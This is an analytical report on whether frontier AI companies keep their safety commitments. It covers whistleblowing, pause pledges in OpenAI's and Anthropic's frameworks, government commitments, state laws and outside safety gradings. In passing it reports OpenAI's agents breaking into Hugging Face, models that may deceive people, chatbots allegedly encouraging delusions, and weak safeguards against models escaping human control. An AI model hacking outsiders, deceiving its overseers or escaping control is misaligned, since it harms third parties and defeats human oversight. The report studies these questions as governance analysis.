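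Owning shares discourages employees from speaking out even without such an agreement, since damaging the company's reputation may also reduce the value of their savings. They also risk retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent saw their career prospects harmed. At least 87 per cent appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons. The sample came from lists of notable cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in reporting the wrongdoing, so the rates may differ for people whose complaints never became public. Still, an AI researcher who has read about such cases has good reason to hesitate.

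American law generally protects employees who report illegal conduct, but training a dangerous model may not be illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, added protections for staff of frontier developers. Someone like Coxon, who thinks the whole strategy is reckless but has seen no rule broken, would have little to report under most of these laws.

Employees who think their company handles safety well rarely resign over it or call a reporter, because they have nothing to complain about. Some worried employees also stay silent, out of fear. We don't know how many people are in each group, so we can't work out from public statements what share of the staff is worried.

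Companies could make it easier for staff to raise concerns internally, and publishing their whistleblowing policies would let outsiders see how they plan to do so. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. In late 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Anthropic was about to become the second major developer to publish one, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published one. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific protections, and noted that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. None of the major developers was publishing figures on how many concerns its staff had raised or what happened as a result.

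The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, has campaigned for the companies to publish both. One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, who would not name the company. Many of the current and former employees AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected an official report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

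These interviews were not a random sample either. AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey, designed with Coventry University, to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns, what stops them from speaking, how they evaluate a concern and where they would take it. AIWI promises a report, but its survey page gives no results. The answers could show how much fear contributes to the silence, but they will not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the different ways Coxon described, because respondents need not name their employer and AIWI does not compare companies.

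## Safety pledges and whether companies kept them

Most frontier developers have written safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond if they find them. These frameworks give outsiders something firmer to check than interviews or resignations. The strictest part is usually a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models that reach a stated danger threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features the frameworks share.

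### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because OpenAI has since had to apply its strictest rules. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It aims to prevent "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. For hacking, the Critical threshold works as follows:

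1. OpenAI defines the threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.
2. OpenAI tests the model. Automated tests come first, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Testers use a version that almost never refuses requests, because attackers would try to get around refusals. Experts can then investigate further. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
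3. The threshold determines the safeguards. A High model needs them before release, but a Critical model also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. They must deal both with people who misuse the model and with a model that does harm on its own.
4. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI controls every step. Its leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions. The promise to halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate.

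OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed OpenAI to release only models rated medium or below. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers.

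The change from OpenAI's 2023 rule to its 2025 thresholds was smaller than it sounds, and other changes matter more. The 2023 rule was based on the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 thresholds are based on what a model can do before safeguards. Under either version, OpenAI could release a model capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon if safeguards reliably prevented the model from doing so.

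| Rule | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking ability | Can attack "all software projects" | Can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
| Critical self-improvement | Can do AI research fully autonomously, such as doubling computing efficiency | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Looser |
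| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the risk ratings | Outsiders test models if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Less careful rivals | No exception | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, with conditions | Looser |
| Persuasion | Covered | Left to other policies | Narrower |

OpenAI's new threshold for self-improvement could come too late. OpenAI calls the second test a "lagging indicator". At five times the 2024 pace, a new generation of models would take about four weeks, so three months at that pace would produce about three generations before the test confirmed a problem. The first test might give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI recognised that it had built a superhuman researcher.

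OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and setting stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI justified an exception to these requirements by arguing that a rival's reckless release would increase the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own precautions could achieve.

### The first Critical model

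In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rules for Critical models. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of such concerns.

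OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and on 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure computing environments. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered. OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

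OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier and now judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI published the safety report for the finished model, its first at the Critical level, alongside a broad release.

OpenAI clearly slowed down, but we can't tell whether it fully kept the pledge. It continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The framework permits this only once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI's posts don't give the exact date when it did. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after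 the warning about Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adds that the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The delays are better evidence of concern than a signature on a letter, because they took up time and computing power that OpenAI could have used to get ahead. But any company whose agents had just hacked an outsider would have had to fix its security, even if it cared only about lawsuits. The hold on the largest run is a stronger sign of concern, because OpenAI said it was also waiting for evidence that its models were aligned.

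### How Anthropic gave up its pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a comparable document. PC Gamer quotes the original pledge, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models.

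The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several smaller retreats before the main one. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its third level of security did not have to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so a few employees capable of stealing one made little difference. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first activated that level.

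The pledge to pause regardless of what others did disappeared on 24 February 2026, in what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The tests had proved ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
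- Governments had moved slowly, and Washington now cared more about competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. This counts in its favour, since far fewer outsiders would have noticed a loose definition than noticed the missing pledge.

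In the policy, Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that signals a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

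Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026 it clarified that it might also pause in cases the two promises don't cover.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research. Under the revised version, AI could do most of the research without crossing the threshold if progress continued at its usual pace because other sources of progress had run out. This holds even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not suggest.

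Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose more. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and grade its progress towards public safety goals, and at least 200 employees must see each risk report in full. But it must seek outside review only if the trust that helps govern the company asks for it, or if a report involves a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot of important information. The policy also requires a "strong argument" for safety where earlier versions listed particular controls, and it is harder for an outsider to check whether an argument is strong enough than whether a control exists.

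### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's pledge was weaker from the start. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, the company said it would pause further development or deployment, or take other safety measures, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

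In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. But a risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable someone to cause a catastrophe. The promise did not mention rivals, but it would not apply if one of them had already released an equally dangerous model, because Meta's would no longer be unique.

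### Moving the goalposts, or refusing to stop alone?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that all four companies had weakened or eliminated their pause pledges. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios noted that the panel included prominent advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents confirm that both companies loosened important rules.

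Anthropic argues in its defence that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Fear of careless rivals explains why all four companies' frameworks contain some form of exception for competition. It also explains why Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, since a delay then would not let a careless rival overtake it. But it does not explain well why OpenAI made independent audits optional, because outside auditors need not slow a company down much. It also does not explain why Anthropic stopped requiring protection against insiders.

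The reviewers' explanation fits the timing of some changes better. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework as Astra reached the highest threshold. But OpenAI made its Critical threshold for hacking easier to reach in 2025 and then announced that its next model had reached it, which a company that only wanted to avoid its own rules would not have done.

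Competition also can't fully explain Anthropic's change of policy, because the company already had powerful rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. Anthropic says it has since become less hopeful that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments and other companies to act. The pledge had always depended on that hope, although some employees had described it to outsiders as binding.

In the Astra episode, OpenAI held back its largest run for several weeks and still released the model soon afterwards, which suggests that a company can tolerate a short pause. The episode provides little evidence about a year-long pause, which is closer to what someone who doubted that alignment was possible would want.

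Anthropic may well take the danger as seriously as it did before it gave up its pledge, but giving it up makes the company's future promises less informative. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

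Companies have also made promises to governments. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief would need the weights to copy the model. Nine more companies joined later, all American except Cohere of Canada and Stability AI of Britain.

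*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to keep security arrangements secret, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights without disclosing it. The public could not tell whether such a company had kept its pledge.

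At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

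Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported that it "remains committed to fulfilling" its promises and pointed to its Preparedness Framework. But it had published that framework five months before the Seoul summit, so this promise required little new work. The deadline seems to have mattered more for companies without a framework. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published one in February 2025. Naver had done so in 2024, while Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the pledge.

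The institute's December 2025 index found that practice still fell short of public commitments, mainly because of "uneven depth, specificity, and quality of implementation" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Anthropic's 2026 policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high, since it lets the company continue if rivals are careless. A threshold that rises whenever a rival is reckless does not limit the danger, even if, as the company could argue, the Seoul text let it choose its own thresholds.

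### The 2026 Accord and the state laws

The companies made further voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers AI in general, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI ("What's In A Name?", Arnold & Porter, November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

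Several of these companies have had safety teams for years, so that part of the agreement requires little change from them. The auditors could matter much more, but the companies are due to hire them before the minimum standards exist. How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors can see and publish. It is too early to say whether any company has kept these promises.

Some states have turned similar promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will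 be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

In 2001, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a law guaranteeing Friendly AI in terms a court could check. These laws largely avoid the problem by letting each company write its own framework. Courts can then check whether the company followed it, but a company can make compliance easy by promising little.

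Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes an early dispute in which a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly the law, SB 53, when it released a coding model in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a company-wide rollout of a model rated High for hacking ability. But the accompanying explanation describes the risk as hacking ability "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only if a model had both abilities. Before SB 53, such an ambiguity would have mattered mainly to OpenAI's reputation.

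The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with the Californian and European rules, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. Keeping the documents separate lets a company promise more than the law requires without necessarily making the extra promises enforceable.

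Conduct that the law requires is weaker evidence of what a company believes than conduct the company chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a law 60 per cent of companies that take the danger seriously would publish a framework, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If we began 50 per cent sure that a company was serious, seeing it publish a framework should raise our estimate to 75 per cent. If a law raised the two rates to 99 and 95 per cent, publication would raise our estimate only to about 51 per cent, because nearly every company would publish.

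Once there is a law, a breach is better evidence of whether a company cares about safety, especially if obeying would have cost little. Anything a company does beyond its legal duties, such as holding back a training run that no statute forbids, also becomes better evidence. New York's largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company the law covers, so a company that didn't care about safety might decide to pay it. But most such companies would probably comply to avoid bad publicity, and that would still make people safer if the safeguards worked.

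## Grading developers from public documents

Outsiders who can't question a company's staff or inspect its models can still read what it publishes. Several groups have systematically collected these documents and used them to rate companies by category, letter grade or percentage. The ratings cover companies whose employees never speak in public, and they let readers compare developers. But a developer that publishes nothing about safety may be careless or may be doing careful work in private.

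### Two censuses of AGI projects

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list everyone building AGI and record how each project dealt with safety. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, found 45 projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely for *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They listed 72 active projects in 37 countries, and worked out that at least 70 had been active in 2017.

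They found the projects by reading earlier surveys of the field, its journal and its conference proceedings, and by searching the web. For the 2020 census they added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub. A project counted as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even an update to its website. They left out teams that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless a team said explicitly that it was trying to build AGI. There were too many of these teams to examine one by one.

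That choice looks unfortunate now, because every frontier developer relies on deep learning. OpenAI and DeepMind still made the list because both had announced that they wanted to build AGI. But Fitzgerald and colleagues searched Alibaba carefully and found no AGI project, and by 2026 the Future of Life Institute was grading Alibaba as one of nine leading AI companies.

The coders put each project into one of four categories based on its public statements about AGI safety. The table shows the results for the 70 projects they identified for 2017 and the 72 for 2020.

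| Engagement with safety | What the coders found | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Dedicated work on AGI safety | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledgement of the issue, but no dedicated work | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | Arguments that the concerns are mistaken | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | Too little to decide | 39 | 38 |

A project didn't have to do much to count as engaged with safety. AGi3, a company in Los Angeles, was rated "moderate" because its founder had mentioned "risks and dangers" in a 2015 interview. That label often shows only that someone at the project had heard of the problem. AERA, an Icelandic project, was rated "active" because its researchers had written about safety, although they argued that certain design principles would make it easy to achieve. If a project acknowledged some dangers and dismissed others, the coders chose the more favourable category. The British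 company Susaro therefore counts as engaged, even though Fitzgerald and colleagues report that it dismissed the risks as implausible if AGI is built correctly.

Both censuses concluded that academic projects paid less attention to safety than corporate ones. The difference in 2020 was small. Of the 42 projects based purely at companies, 19 (45 per cent) were rated active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 (38 per cent) based purely at universities. If one more professor had made a statement like the one from AGi3's founder, the university share would have been 46 per cent, slightly higher than the corporate share.

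The gap was a little wider between projects with different goals. Eleven of the 20 projects that aimed only to benefit humanity were engaged with safety, compared with 4 of the 11 that aimed only to advance knowledge. Some of this difference is to be expected from the method, because a team that publishes a page about how AGI will help people is already writing about AGI's effects on society and has an obvious place to mention the dangers.

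### Why silence was hard to code

More than half of the projects had published too little for the coders to classify. Some of these teams probably never thought about safety, but others may have thought about it a good deal. AIBrain's chief scientist, for example, had previously worked on AI safety, but not for AIBrain, so the coders left the company as "unspecified". They had also put Leabra, a University of Colorado project, in that category in 2017, but moved it to "moderate" when they found a paper they had overlooked. Many projects were the hobby of one person, who might post code on GitHub without having a reason to write about its risks.

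Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret the silence in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In presenting the results, they call the data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect". In discussing the study's limits, they write that it "may be quite likely" that many projects have safety concerns they have not published. The second reading is safer. Based on the census, the share of all projects engaged with safety could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if none of the silent projects cared about it, to 94 per cent, if all of them did.

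Counting projects also gives a hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind, although the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Yudkowsky's forecast was about the most advanced projects, so a few entries on the list matter far more than the rest. The four largest in 2020 were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic projects in Switzerland that simulated brains. OpenAI and DeepMind were then collaborating on AGI safety research. The census therefore supports his expectation that the leaders would see a problem to work on, at least for those two companies, but it doesn't show whether they were doing enough about it.

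### How the AI Safety Index works

Since 2024 the Future of Life Institute has examined far fewer developers in much more detail. It published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026, covering nine companies. The grades came about as follows:

1. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. They grouped the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.
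2. They sent each company a survey with 35 questions about practices that companies rarely disclose. Five of the nine replied.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could give each indicator as much weight as they liked.
4. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

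The overall grade covers many things that have little to do with controlling a superintelligence, including watermarks, user privacy and military contracts. The existential safety grade is closer to Yudkowsky's concern. It depends on four indicators: whether the company has a credible strategy for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, whether it monitors and restrains the models it uses internally, what safety research it publishes, and how it supports outside researchers.

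| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

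The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary says that no company "exceeds C-" on existential safety, and the full report repeats the phrase. But the highest grade in every table of the full report is a D+. The phrase is true, since a D+ does not exceed a C-, but it suggests that the best companies scored one step higher than they did. A D+ was still a slight improvement, since according to the institute, no company scored above a D in either edition published in 2025.

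### Why the existential safety grades were so low

The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for the most advanced AI. These three did better than the rest because they published more research and gave more support to outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". After the previous edition, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" to see companies pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it.

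Some of the criticism concerned the companies' choice of methods. Anthropic and others use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to try to find out whether a model is deceiving people. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", because a company that catches a model deceiving people must still find a way to stop it. That is true, but detection is useful if the company is then willing to withhold the model from release.

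A reviewer also argued that alignment is the wrong main strategy, because many of the worst harms so far came from models that complied too readily with their users. Some chatbots have allegedly encouraged users' delusions or suicidal thoughts, and others have helped hackers. These cases illustrate the difference between an aligned system and a Friendly one, and they are a good reason to want more than obedience. But a superintelligence that nobody can direct at all would not be much better.

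A low grade can therefore mean that a company has done little, or that it has done a lot of work of a kind the reviewers don't trust. Yudkowsky's 2013 verdict on AI projects was ambiguous in the same way. But on the central point, there is evidence from inside a company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He could see its unpublished work, and he has no reason to share any bias the reviewers may have against his employer.

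### Who the reviewers are

The institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. It did not try to include people who think the danger is overstated. Stuart Russell has warned about uncontrolled AI for years. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The other four are academics who work on machine learning or AI governance.

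A panel that included Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor would probably have graded existential safety differently, since someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming won't fail a company for having no plan to control it. The reviewers' opinions matter less when an indicator is factual, such as Mistral's lack of a published safety framework.

The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of indicators. One of the ten under information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. An assessor should not grade companies on how much they cooperate with it or support its campaigns. A third indicator rewards leaders who talk publicly about catastrophic risk. That is relevant to whether they believe in the danger, but a company could make its products safer without its chief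 executive discussing the risk publicly.

### Does the ranking depend on disclosure?

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised their grades. Recalculating the ranking without the information sharing domain is one way to check how much it depends on openness.

Anthropic's grades in the six domains are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. As numbers they are 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Mistral has five Fs and a D- for information sharing, which average 0.12. Information sharing was the best domain for both companies. Without it, Anthropic's average falls to 2.40 and Mistral's to zero, so the gap between them hardly changes.

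These figures are approximate because the published letter grades are less precise than the scores behind them. The institute seems to round down. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 appears as a C+ (2.3), though it is nearly a B- (2.7). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's risk assessment score as 2.54, which the institute's table also shows as a C+.

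We can get closer by starting from the overall scores, which have two decimal places. If *S* is a company's overall score and *I* is its score for information sharing, the average of its other five domains is

(6*S* − *I*) / 5

Anthropic's B+ means that *I* is at least 3.3 and less than 3.7, so its other domains average between 2.45 and 2.53. The same calculation gives OpenAI 2.14 to 2.20, Google DeepMind 1.81 to 1.87, and Meta 1.24 to 1.32. The lowest are xAI at 0.52 to 0.58, DeepSeek at 0.36 to 0.42, and Mistral at 0.20 to 0.26. Only Z.ai and Alibaba could change places, and they were already nearly tied. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could close the gap between those two by changing one grade by one step.

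So the ranking does not depend on the information sharing domain. But it may still depend on disclosure, because the reviewers used published documents in the other domains too. A company that keeps its safety tests secret will do badly on risk assessment even if the tests are excellent.

The current harms domain relies less on what companies choose to publish, since it includes outside benchmark tests and reports of actual incidents. The top three companies still rank highest there, with a B- for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta's D-. In risk assessment, the two Chinese companies got an F, while the top three each got a C+.

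Z.ai and Alibaba may make well-behaved chatbots and do almost nothing to test for dangerous abilities, or they may test more than they publish. Because of the second possibility, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. According to the guide, Chinese companies face binding rules and may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government doesn't expect them. We can't tell from the grades which explanation is right, and good behaviour in an ordinary chatbot is poor evidence of how a company would handle a much more powerful system.

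Being open can also hurt a company's grade. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal deployment, and it admitted that the testing ended only "after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers told it to evaluate the risks before internal use began. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they gave the reviewers nothing specific to criticise on this point.

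Detail can raise a grade even while a company's promises get weaker. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although the company had dropped its pause pledge in between. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and praised its definitions, thresholds and provisions for outside review. A new reviewer had also joined the panel, which may account for part of the rise.

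### What the companies and the institute say

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that a handful of companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a danger.

Mistral is right about part of the index. One indicator is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is practically impossible once anyone can download the model. The index also gives little credit for letting outsiders study a model more thoroughly than they could if it were closed. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek release open models too, and all three scored higher than Mistral. A company that releases open models can also publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised at the Seoul summit that it would. Mistral's customers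 can add controls against ordinary misuse, but few of them could detect that a model's goals had gone wrong in training.

Most of the companies now answer the survey, after showing little interest at first, and Tegmark sees this as progress. "It shows that they care," he told Axios. But they may care about their reputation rather than safety. Filling in the questionnaire takes a few days of staff time at most, and it improves one of the grades.

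The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it may undervalue things that are difficult to measure, "such as safety culture".

### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has examined their safety frameworks much more closely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted parts:

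- **Identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and how it would notice new ones.
- **Analysis:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that.
- **Treatment:** what safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- **Governance:** who makes the decisions, and who can challenge them.

A company got 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework did not mention it, 50 per cent if the framework covered it moderately well, and 100 per cent if nothing was missing. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent.

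| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
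| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

A score of 34 per cent here is not like 34 per cent in a school exam. Stelling and colleagues call their standard "aspirational" and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent, if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. This is a fairer target, because at least one company has already made each of those promises.

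The frameworks were particularly weak on measures to stop a model from escaping human control, the problem that worried Yudkowsky. The median score was 6 per cent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30 per cent. Most companies described research they hoped to do. All twelve also scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

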